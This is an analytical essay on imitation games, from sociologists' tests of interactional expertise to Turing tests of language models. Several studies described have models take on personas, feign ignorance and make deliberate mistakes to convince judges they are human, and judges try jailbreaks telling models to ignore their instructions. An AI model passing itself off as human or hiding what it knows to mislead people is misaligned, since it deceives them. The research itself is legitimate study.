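In 2007 Collins and Evans tested people who had been blind from a very early age. Their strong interactional hypothesis is that someone who has learned only through talk can be indistinguishable in conversation from a practitioner. They say they did not really believe it, and were surprised not to find the point at which it failed. Blind judges caught nearly all the sighted imitators (a ratio of 0.86), while sighted judges did little better than chance against blind imitators (0.13). This counts against French's view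 that enough questions will reveal a physical difference between the players, although the games had only six to eight questions, far fewer than he had in mind.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, used a different design and got a different result. In the original game, each judge makes up the questions, and some judges ask better ones than others. Arsal and colleagues used a single scenario so that every judge would have the same material. Eight blind people (seven blind from birth, one from the age of three) and eight sighted people imagined crossing a road at a city junction with traffic lights and described aloud what they would notice and do. Each person did this twice, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group, which produced 32 descriptions.

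The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who seldom met blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. They read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and said whether each was genuine. Arsal and colleagues scored the judges with *d′*, which measures how well someone can tell two things apart, separately from any general tendency to prefer one answer. A *d′* of 0 is chance performance, and a judge with a *d′* of 1 and no such tendency would be right about 69% of the time.

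Blind judges could tell sighted imitators from blind people (*d′* = 0.94), as the theory predicts. Sighted judges could also tell blind imitators from sighted people (*d′* = 0.67), although Arsal and colleagues had predicted they would perform at chance. The specialists could do this too (*d′* = 0.40), but the blind judges could not do it reliably.

Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus's view of the body might explain this. A sighted person can get some idea of blindness by closing her eyes, but someone blind from birth can't try out seeing. Another possible explanation is that sighted people rarely discuss how they cross a road, so blind people have had little chance to learn about it from conversation. Either explanation is a problem for the strong interactional hypothesis, which covers any test that uses only language.

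One weakness of the study is that the blind speakers always gave their truthful description first, while the sighted speakers always pretended first. Another is that truthful descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words, against 184 for the sighted imitations, so judges could have caught some sighted imitators by length alone. Length does not explain how sighted judges caught the blind imitators, whose descriptions were about as long as those of sighted people. These judges also could not ask follow-up questions, which should have made their task harder. The earlier ratio of 0.13 was slightly above chance, so the two studies may disagree more about how often sighted people notice a blind imitator than about whether they can.

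### Collins as a gravitational wave physicist

Collins also played the imitator himself. A gravitational wave physicist set seven questions by email, and Collins and another physicist from the field answered them. Nine other gravitational wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven said they could not tell which set was his, and two thought he was the real physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a summary of Jim Giles's report in *Nature*, gives the same count. Some retellings exaggerate the result. In Back of Mind's *faking versus making*, all but one of the judges pick Collins, which would be much more impressive than seven judges declining to choose.

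The judges gave no correct verdicts, two incorrect ones and seven undecided, so the identification ratio was −0.22. The test was easier than a free conversation. The organisers banned mathematical questions, which would have exposed Collins because he couldn't do the calculations. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who his PhD supervisor was or what he wore. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance, and the judges could not ask their own questions. These restrictions make sense if the aim is to test whether Collins understood the physics that physicists talk about, but they mean he did not show that he could pass for a physicist in free conversation.

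Banning personal questions can make a large difference to an imitation game. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) recruited ten groups of three people who knew one another. In each round, one person tried to pass for another (the target) while the third judged, and all three discussed a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic forfeited the prize for that round. The rule was meant to prevent questions that would make the game trivial, such as what the judge had given the target for a birthday.

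By 2015 Collins was going to only about one physics meeting a year and suspected that his expertise was fading. The Cardiff physicist who had helped with the first test wrote eight new questions. This time Collins wanted comparisons, so three gravitational wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work also answered them. Markers who didn't know who had written the answers gave each one 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32.

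| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated their colleagues, and well above the astronomers. This partly answers the Physics World reviewer who preferred a referee who was a physicist from another field to one who was a well-informed sociologist. On these questions, at least, general training in physics did not make up for a lack of contact with the field. But refereeing also involves checking calculations and data, which the test did not cover, and three astronomers are a small sample.

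When Collins marked the answers himself, he found that he had fallen behind. One question asked why physicists might build a detector underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape tiny changes in gravity caused by wind, which alters the density of the air, and he marked the physicists down for answering differently. After many inquiries he learned that his answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the wind mattered little and that small ripples in the ground were a more serious problem. His mistake supports his and Evans's idea that interactional expertise decays without contact with practitioners, though he is only one case. It also shows a limit of the test, because the specialists' total for Collins gave little sign of the decline.

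### Gender, sexuality and religion

Evans used the game in a course on research methods, where students played games about sexuality and religion. This led to a much larger project. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), the European Research Council gave about €2.26 million for 2011 to 2016 to develop the game as a way of comparing societies. Researchers ran games in Palermo, Granada, Wrocław, Budapest, Rotterdam, Trondheim, Cape Town and Helsinki, mostly about sexuality and religion. One early aim was to find out how many players they needed for the ratio to stay about the same when they repeated a game in the same place.

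Live games need three people at once, so the project also used a four-phase design. Arminen and Simonen describe how it was used for a game on religion at the University of Helsinki in 2013. First, 20 active Christians and 20 nonreligious students played live and took turns in each role. Then 175 more nonreligious students, posing as Christians, answered questions that the Christian judges had asked. The researchers combined these answers with genuine ones from the first phase to make new transcripts, and 50 more active Christians judged them. This design produces many verdicts without a live game for each one, but the later judges can't follow up an answer that makes them suspicious.

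One Christian judge asked the players what grace meant to them and whether anyone could misuse it. The first player treated *armo*, the Finnish word for grace, as an acronym for a phrase about undeserved love, and said people misuse grace if they accept it without wanting to put their lives right. The second said grace comes only from God, so nobody can misuse it. The judge was sure the first player knew the subject and found the second too vague. The second answer sounds pious enough to an outsider, and someone who had read a little theology could probably have written it.

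The Helsinki games on religion gave a ratio of 0.65, close to the 0.68 found in Cardiff. Arminen and Simonen tentatively conclude that in both places active Christians have become a subculture that other people know little about, while Christians know the nonreligious world well. They warn that the detailed comparison was still unfinished.

Men and women were much better at imitating each other. The ratio was 0.16 for men posing as women and 0.10 for women posing as men, a difference that could easily be chance. The journalist Matthew Reisz found the task difficult when he visited Cardiff. In Reisz (2017), *The imitation game*, he recalls judging a man and a woman posing as a man, and confidently choosing the wrong one. Collins and Evans say that both male and female judges do better than chance in a more refined version of the game.

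### Minorities, majorities and active groups

In most of these games the minority passes more easily. Collins and Evans say this is because minorities have to learn how the majority talks. Finnish researchers have examined this claim with groups of different social standing. *The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018) describes games between native Finns and Finnish Somalis, a community that began arriving as refugees in the 1990s and that Finns place near the bottom of the country's ethnic hierarchy. Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2023) used the game in *Acculturation Among Finnish Somalis* to study bicultural fluency, the ability to talk as a member of either group.

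These games can test Collins and Evans's assumption that members of a minority hear a lot of the majority's talk. Blind and colour-blind people grow up in families and schools full of people who can see colours. A minority that the majority keeps at a distance may hear much less of the majority's talk, although its members have more reason to learn it. The researchers also played games with Swedish-speaking Finns, a minority that is overrepresented in elite positions. Comparing the two minorities can help separate the effect of belonging to a small group from the effect of being excluded.

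In *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise* (2019), Arminen, Segersven and Simonen reject the claim that minorities have greater interactional expertise and call the advantage "illusory". They argue that the results depend on whether people actively maintain a group or it is only a latent category. Active Christians meet, worship together and share a vocabulary. Nonreligious people may have nothing in common except that they don't do these things. If so, they have little special talk for an outsider to master, and a Christian who passes as nonreligious may not have mastered any.

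This is a serious problem for the religion games and perhaps for the colour games, since people who see colours normally don't form a social group either. It matters less for Collins's physics test, because gravitational wave physicists are an active group with its own difficult language, and the astronomers' low marks show that outsiders don't learn it easily.

### Whether a fooled judge is a poor judge

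Ribeiro and Lima take the objection further and argue that the game measures judges more than imitators. In their view, a good judge has to ask questions that the two groups would answer differently, which requires knowing something about both. Colour-blind judges can do this, as the traffic light question illustrates. Colour-sighted judges take their own way of seeing for granted and may be unable to think of a question that a colour-blind person would get wrong, so colour-blind imitators pass, they argue, because the questions are easy.

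Collins and Evans accept that all three players affect the result and say that their early analysis paid too much attention to the imitator. But they reply that colour-blind judges know what colour-sighted people believe only from talking with them, and that this knowledge is itself interactional expertise. Colour-blind imitators still have to give plausible answers, however weak the questions are.

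Both replies are fair, but neither fixes the control condition, because reversing the roles changes the judge as well as the imitator. A colour-blind judge's success in catching a sighted imitator doesn't show whether a sighted judge could catch anyone. A better control would put a poor imitator before the same judges. The 2015 physics test did something like this, and the physicists who gave Collins 25 points gave the astronomers only 19. The social scientists outside the field gave everyone between 17 and 20, so a high mark from them would have meant very little. For colour, a poor imitator would be hard to find, since almost everybody has grown up hearing about colours.

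The ratio is also weak evidence about any individual, as Collins and Evans acknowledge. A ratio of 0.33 could mean that judges always catch a third of the imitators and can only guess about the other two-thirds, who have full command of the talk. It could also mean that no imitator has full command and each has a two-in-three chance of being caught. Experimenters could distinguish these cases by putting each imitator before many judges, as the physics test did with Collins.

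### Measuring differences or producing them

Wehrens (2018), in *Experimentation in the sociology of science*, distinguishes two ways of interpreting the game. On a representational reading, the groups and their differences exist beforehand and the game measures them. On a generative reading, the game also helps to produce the differences it reports. Wehrens reinterpreted several past experiments generatively. Collins and Evans liked this empirical part but criticised how he framed his argument. Wehrens replied in *The Imitation Game* (2019) that they had mostly misunderstood him and that he had meant to show what the game could offer as a form of experiment.

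The Helsinki game gives some support to the generative reading. Its organisers asked for students who were either active Christians or nonreligious. Arminen and Simonen say that people who found this division awkward may have stayed away, though they cannot tell how many did. Those who came had to speak for one side, and judges had to look for questions that would separate the two. A student who went to church at Christmas but wasn't sure what she believed would have fit neither group, so the groups may have looked further apart than they are in Finnish life.

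This objection is much weaker for blindness or perfect pitch, which people have or lack regardless of the experiment. For religion, the organisers could also have recruited students who fell between the two groups and asked them to pose as members of each group in turn. If many of them passed as both, the choice of players would explain much of the high ratio.

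## Whether machines now pass, and what was measured

In imitation games between people, a wrong verdict can mean that the imitator talked well or that the judge asked poor questions. The same uncertainty applies to the claim that language models now pass the Turing test. The strongest evidence for that claim is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026).

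### Three players and five minutes

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human target. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which chat was with the person. Players sent one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. A typical chat had about eight messages, four from each side.

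The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s. Each language model received a prompt, which is a set of written instructions that it processes before the conversation. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied the rules, some recent news, and facts that the human players would know, such as what the study paid. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, fairly introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

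The table shows how often each machine fooled the judge.

| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

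The students did better than the Prolific workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the students were judging fellow students and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a real student in more than two-thirds of games.

Since five minutes may be too short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study of 15-minute games with 205 Prolific workers. A typical chat had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59% of its games, a margin over half that was barely statistically significant. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

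### How the criterion decides the verdict

GPT-4.5 without a persona won 36% of its games, so judges identified it correctly in 64%. This fulfils Turing's forecast that by the year 2000 judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. But 64% is still well above the 50% that judges would get by guessing, so the machine fails a test that requires it to win half its games.

The result also depends on who the judges are. Under the rule Jones and Bergen applied to the persona models, the same machine would fail with students but pass with Prolific workers alone, because its 42% with them was not significantly below chance.

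Turing's forecast makes a particularly poor pass mark. In 73 games with Prolific workers, ELIZA finished two wins short of 30%. In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the University of Reading treated the forecast as the rule and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin and colleagues count this among the misreadings of Turing that their experiment was meant to avoid.

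Turing's actual criterion compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, but Jones and Bergen did not run that game. If we use the New Zealand baseline, in which the man fooled 57% of judges, GPT-4.5 with its persona is well above it, GPT-5 is just above it at 59%, and LLaMa-3.1 is just below it at 56%. The last two results are too close to the baseline to mean much, because it rests on 37 games with different players in another country.

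### Why a result at chance is not enough

A machine that wins about half its games may still be distinguishable from a person. The conclusion that nobody can tell them apart depends on a null result, a failure to find a difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a difference that exists.

Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%, which is not significantly different from guessing. But if judges really could pick the right player 65% of the time, a 20-round experiment would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which ended almost exactly at chance, had only 36 games.

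Jones and Bergen had many more games, but some of their results are still imprecise. Students played 108 games against LLaMa-3.1 with its persona and were right in 55% of them. A rough calculation that treats the games as independent gives a range of 45% to 64% for their true accuracy, so they may have been guessing or able to spot the machine six times out of ten. Experimenters could address this by deciding beforehand how small a difference they would ignore. A margin of error of five percentage points would require nearly 400 games for each machine.

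More games would not help if the judges weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, much as Collins and Evans used a control condition. If the judges had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half its games too, but it won only 23%.

This check is useful but crude, since a judge who can spot ELIZA may miss subtler signs. GPT-4o is a better check, although Jones and Bergen included it mainly as a baseline. Judges identified it in 79% of games even though it writes fluently, so they could recognise at least one modern language model when it had no persona.

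Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, draw the opposite lesson from ELIZA. They think a program this simple should have fooled far fewer people, and that its score suggests the test was badly designed. They also object that Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for correct verdicts and had the same people play both judge and target, which might have confused them. Some judges may well have been careless, but Jones and Bergen found that many of those who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI system. These judges had paid attention to the conversation but were wrong about how a machine would behave.

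### Winning more than half

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, an identification ratio of −0.46. This differs from chance, and anyone who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of the games. Something in the chats therefore distinguished the machine from the people, but judges misread it.

*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) describes Turing's game as a test of indistinguishability, and on a strict reading GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the people it played against. Rahimov and colleagues go further and argue that a machine can't be more human than people are, so a win rate above 50% shows that the experiment went wrong.

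Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each player with their own idea of what people and machines are like. People fit that idea to different degrees, so one person might regularly beat another at seeming human, and a machine might beat most people. This explains the score well and means that a high score need not come from a faulty experiment. It also means that the win rate measures how well a machine meets judges' expectations, not how closely its talk resembles people's. A 73% win rate is therefore more alarming than 50% to someone worried about fraud, although 50% would be a better sign that the machine talks as people do.

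### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result in New Zealand. In 37 games between a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, all but one of the judges identified the machine. Fewer than half had identified the man in the baseline game, so GPT-4-Turbo failed Turing's criterion by a wide margin.

The judges sat in a room with two laptops, one for each player, and labelled each laptop with a sticky note once they had decided. The games had no time limit and lasted 14 minutes on average. Most of the judges and targets were students of psychology, engineering or law. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, in keeping with Turing's 1952 rule against expert jurors.

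Much of the conflict with Jones and Bergen disappears when one compares similar machines. Their nearest equivalent to GPT-4-Turbo is GPT-4o without a persona, which the San Diego students identified in 83% of games. This is not very far from the 97% for GPT-4-Turbo, and chance may explain part of the remaining difference, since one study had only 54 games and the other 37.

The prompts probably explain some of it too. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the judges' own university, to answer in formal language in at most two sentences, to make frequent grammatical errors, and seldom to ask a question back. It would be odd for a student to chat in formal sentences with mistakes added. In Jones and Bergen's games, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so a less suitable prompt could easily have made GPT-4-Turbo lose many of its games.

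Temtsin and colleagues put more weight on time. Only 4 of their 74 games, counting both kinds, ended within five minutes, and they argue that a five-minute limit discourages judges from examining the players properly. Their data don't settle this. They found no link between a game's length and whether the judge was right, but with only one wrong verdict against the machine, a link could hardly have shown up. Jones and Bergen's third study is better evidence, because it gave judges about as long as the New Zealand judges had chosen to take, and those judges still did no better than chance against either persona model. More time may help judges a little, since LLaMa-3.1's win rate among Prolific workers was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones, but that difference could be chance.

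The judges also differed. Those in New Zealand shared a university with the human players, came to a laboratory and rehearsed the procedure at least twice. This may have made them more careful than people playing at home for money. Sharing a university can't be the whole explanation, because the San Diego students also shared one with the human players and GPT-4.5 still fooled most of them.

The model and its prompt therefore seem the most likely causes, but nobody has run the same model with the same prompt under both sets of conditions. Rahimov and colleagues came closest by giving the same model a simple test and an enhanced one. In the simple test, the judge chatted with one partner for two minutes. The enhanced test used two side-by-side chats over five minutes, and added a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for the judge and the human player if the judge was right. The model could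 pass a version of the simple test but failed the enhanced one. Because the researchers changed all these conditions at once, it is hard to tell which mattered. The partner in the simple test was also always a machine, so a judge who answered "AI" every time would have had a perfect score.

### What judges asked

Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, rather than asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves as Turing had imagined. They asked about the players' day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. In 19% they asked outright whether a player was human, and in 13% they checked whether the player knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A game could fit more than one category.

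Judges explained their verdicts in a similar way. The most common kind of reason (27%) was a player's writing style, such as a typing mistake or wording that seemed more human. The second most common (23%) was the flow of the conversation, for example when a player kept avoiding questions. Many judges could say only that one player felt right.

The most successful judges typed nonsense, hit keys at random, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it was told before. Few judges tried these tactics, and those who did may have been more skilful in other ways, so it isn't certain that the tactics themselves worked. Experimenters could test this by assigning the tactics to judges at random.

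Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and models have learned from it, so talk of bodily experience exposes a machine less than Dreyfus and French might have expected. French designed his questions about teddy bears and dry leaves to avoid what people usually write about, so this result doesn't refute him, but it suggests that judges will not think of such questions for themselves.

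Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting them. The San Diego students asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers. But they were also more accurate with nearly every other kind of question, so their choice of questions cannot explain most of their advantage.

These habits weaken the argument that a machine that passes is intelligent. Dennett's defence of the test relied on judges who could move to any subject. Jones and Bergen's judges were free to do this, but they had only about four messages to each player. Most of them asked what the players had been doing that day, which tests whether a model can make small talk.

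### Why ignorance helped

When judges chose a player as the human because it didn't know something, they were right more often than when they gave most other reasons. A language model can answer questions on nearly any subject, so to pass it has to withhold answers that a randomly chosen student couldn't give, such as the capital of Burkina Faso or an explanation of how a heat pump works.

Turing expected that a machine would have to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to pass as human. Machines would now have to do the same with almost everything a judge might ask. Kabbach argued that the game has always tested for average human intelligence, including its errors, whereas companies build language models to be as correct as possible, so he thought such models were unlikely to pass. He allowed that someone could train them to make the mistakes ordinary people make, but said those mistakes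 are hard to specify.

Jones and Bergen's results support his reasoning better than his prediction. The models passed with a persona but fell below chance overall without one, even though the prompt told them that they were in a Turing test. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news report on the study, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew.

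The evidence for this is indirect, because the persona made the model young, shy and informal as well as less knowledgeable, and nobody has tested these changes separately. Temtsin and colleagues note that a similar persona, which Jones and Bergen used in an earlier study, resembles Eugene Goostman, whose builders presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges may forgive a lot in a player who seems to be a child writing in a foreign language. A bored teenager who answers in a few words of slang also has an excuse for not knowing things, and gives the judge less to examine.

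A pass is hard to read as a measure of intelligence, because GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, with the same parameters and training in both cases. The extra wins came from a paragraph of instructions that people had written. Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that takes.

Jones and Bergen defend the pass by arguing, fairly, that every program needs instructions and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting it was an AI system. They also argue that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because a machine that wins half its games must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This is less convincing. If judges decide mainly by style, a machine with a lively style can beat a real person who writes dully, without either showing much intelligence. Jones and Bergen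 wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. That experiment would be easy to run and would show how much of the machine's lead came from the role.

None of this shows that the models lack intelligence. To hide knowledge convincingly, a model needs some sense of what the other person would expect it to know, which is a social skill. But a model can fail the test by knowing too much, so the test is a poor measure of its abilities. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a player seems, and that in 1950 seeming human and being intelligent were harder to tell apart than they are now.

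### Judges who only read, and judges that are machines

People often read machine-written conversation without taking part in it, for example on social media. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, had 109 students read 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which a judge questioned one hidden player. The original judges identified the player correctly in 64.8% of these games, and the readers did so in 48.6%. The readers took the best version of GPT-4 for a human 78% of the time, and real people only 58% of the time.

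Judges seem to do better when they can ask their own questions. The comparison is imperfect, because the readers were students and the original judges came from social media. But the readers recognised ELIZA 85% of the time, so they were not simply careless. They did worse with longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the original judges had stopped early when a player gave itself away, which would leave the clearest evidence in the shortest chats.

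Rathi and colleagues also had two language models judge the transcripts. GPT-4 was right in 36.4% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 31.4%, both well below chance. Both models tended to mistake people for machines and vice versa.

Newer machine judges do much better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's three-player games. The human judges in those games had been right on about 55% of the pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right on about 78%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on about 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, on about 89%.

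Giving the machine player a persona made it harder for both language models and people to detect. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% without a persona to 59% with one, and human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero was about as accurate in both cases. It relies on how probable the wording is according to a language model, and the persona evidently left those patterns in place. GPTZero was much worse than the language models at recognising ELIZA, which doesn't use a language model to produce text.

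The chats with persona models therefore contained evidence of which player was the machine, but human judges failed to use it. Some of the machine judges' success may not carry over to other players, because these judges are newer than the models they judged and their training data may have included text from those models. Even so, their results show that GPT-4.5's conversation differed from a person's. GPT-4.5 still passed, because Turing asked only whether a human judge could tell the machine from the person.

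Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment around this distinction. People and language models answered questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding, and 3,824 human judges saw the answers in pairs, one from a person and one from a model. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to tell the answers apart by features such as length, typing mistakes and punctuation. It was correct about 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5, so the newer model wrote more like a person, but its answers were still easy to distinguish from people's.

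Human judges' performance fell much more than the statistical model's. When they had to pick the human answer, their *d′* (where 0 is chance) fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2.0 as a judge. People did better when they had to pick the machine's answer, with a *d′* of 0.77 against GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users had an advantage in this version. Jones and Bergen had asked their judges to pick the human, so the wording of the question may have made their machines look slightly better. But Zhao and colleagues used single written answers, and judges in a live chat might behave differently.

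People are sometimes better judges than machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, people were right 73% of the time and the best of nine AI models 63%.

### Models released in 2026

The live games run by Jones and Bergen and by Temtsin and colleagues used only models from 2025 or earlier. Models released in 2026 have appeared mainly in other roles; GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, judged old transcripts. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes 2026 models but compares AI agents with one another, not with people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into four-player group chats. The players talked for three minutes and then had to say which of the others were human. People sometimes took the models for humans, but the experiment was too small and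 the chats too short to show how well the models would do under closer questioning.

A stronger model is not necessarily better at imitating a human. Using the same persona, GPT-4.5 won 76% of its short games with Prolific workers, while GPT-5 won 59% of its long games. The extra time may explain the difference, or the persona may have suited the older model better. Judges are also changing as they get used to chatbots, so repeating the 2025 games with the same models might now give different results.

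## Machines tested as members of particular communities

Researchers have asked language models to pass as rock climbers, Finns, fellow students and one particular man, before judges familiar with the group or the man. These studies combine the usual test of language models, in which the machine only has to pass as human, with the sociologists' games between people, in which the imitator has to pass as a member of the judge's own group.

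An insider can ask about things that outsiders rarely hear of and can notice slightly wrong answers, which should make the test harder for the machine than small talk with a stranger. A pass also shows something more specific than that the machine seems human, for example that it can talk like a climber. But insiders don't always ask good questions. Colour-sighted judges did little better than chance at telling who was colour-blind, although they had seen colours all their lives.

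### Fear on the rock

Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a pilot study with climbers as judges and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 as the imitator. The climbers could ask anything they thought would separate a fellow climber from a machine. The model passed in several areas of talk but fell short on knowledge that comes from experience, especially bodily experience. According to Segersven and Mannila, in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, the model was convincing when it used climbing jargon and facts, but not when it discussed fear or the discipline of training.

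Dreyfus, who thought that people draw on their bodies when they talk, would have expected ChatGPT-4 to fail. But climbers write a great deal about being frightened, so a model has plenty of material to imitate. ChatGPT-4 may have failed because its makers trained it to be a helpful assistant, and an assistant asked about fear tends to give advice. A better prompt might have helped, since asking GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its win rate in Jones and Bergen's games.

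The pilot would be more informative if human imitators had answered the same questions. One imitator could be someone who has never climbed but has spent years among climbers. Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis predicts that such a person could pass even on questions about fear. If the climbers identified this person as well as the machine, they would be detecting a lack of climbing experience, which the machine shares with most people. If they identified only the machine, the cause could be its lack of a body, its lack of time among climbers, or its prompt. Another useful imitator would be someone who had only read about climbing, because that person's position is closest to the model's.

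Segersven (2024) chose climbers, vegans and scientists for the games planned in *What Sets Us Apart?* to probe embodiment, morality and tacit knowledge, which the plan describes as known limits of AI.

Professional programmers have also judged a language model in this kind of game. In one exchange that Segersven and Mannila print, the judge asked what the players did when they got stuck on a programming task. The model listed orderly steps, from understanding the problem and checking error messages to reading documentation and asking colleagues. The human programmer began with "It depends on the problem", then described searching existing code or the web and, if really stuck, asking a colleague who seemed likely to know about the topic.

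The judge chose the right player partly because problems differ, which made the less straightforward answer more believable, and partly because the other answer read like a list. Only the first reason depends on knowing what programming is like. Anyone who has used a chatbot might have noticed the list, and an instruction in the prompt could have prevented it.

### A test in Finnish

A whole nation is a much looser community than a group of climbers. *Cultural Competence in Context*, by Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen, reports a Turing test in Finnish that they expected the machine to fail. Models learn from far less Finnish text than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finns are also among Europe's heaviest users of AI, so they might know how a chatbot writes. In earlier games between people, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in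 Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Before collecting the data, Segersven and Henttonen preregistered their prediction that judges would identify the model more often than chance.

Thirty-six people recruited through a participant database at Tampere University in May 2026 completed the game. Each person judged one game while answering questions in another. The judge typed a question and saw two answers together, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. The judge then chose which answer they thought was the human's, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and explained the choice. Judges had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict, and asked about five on average. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

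Segersven and Henttonen told the model about the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt that would help a language model answer credibly. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, dodges some questions and is unsure of things. The prompt ruled out lists, textbook-like structure and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human player's.

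Other researchers can repeat this procedure for another language or profession without inventing a character. The procedure also bears on Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out for themselves what it takes to appear human. When asked, ChatGPT 5.2 described a role much like the one Jones and Bergen wrote by hand, with the same informality and gaps in knowledge. It may have learned some of this from published accounts of earlier Turing tests. Segersven and Henttonen did not compare the prompt with a handwritten one, or with no persona at all, so it is unclear how much the prompt helped.

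Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided. The identification ratio was therefore 1/36, or 0.03. This is not significantly different from 0, so the model passed by the rule the researchers had set beforehand.

The sample was small, so the ratio has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −0.30 to 0.36. If a correct verdict counts as 1, an undecided one as 0 and an incorrect one as −1, the standard deviation of the 36 scores is 0.97. Dividing by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of 0.16, and the interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the ratio.

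This excludes the kind of failure sociologists often see in human imitators, such as the ratio of 0.65 in the Helsinki games on religion. It also narrowly excludes 0.40, which corresponds to judges being right 70% of the time. It doesn't exclude 0.28, the ratio for GPT-4.5 without a persona, and Jones and Bergen's judges could tell that model from a person. The Finnish judges may therefore have been somewhat able to spot the machine, and the result is weak evidence about whether the model did better or worse in Finnish than other models did in English.

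Matching the length of the human player's answers may have helped the model too. Segersven and Henttonen wanted to stop judges from using length as a clue, which is sensible if the aim is to test knowledge of Finnish life. But in an ordinary conversation, a machine would have to work out for itself how much a person would write.

### How spoken Finnish misled the judges

Segersven and Henttonen also classified the reason behind each of the 178 verdicts that judges gave after single questions. The table shows how well each kind of reason worked.

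| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing mistakes | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings, tastes or routines | 73 | 0.14 |
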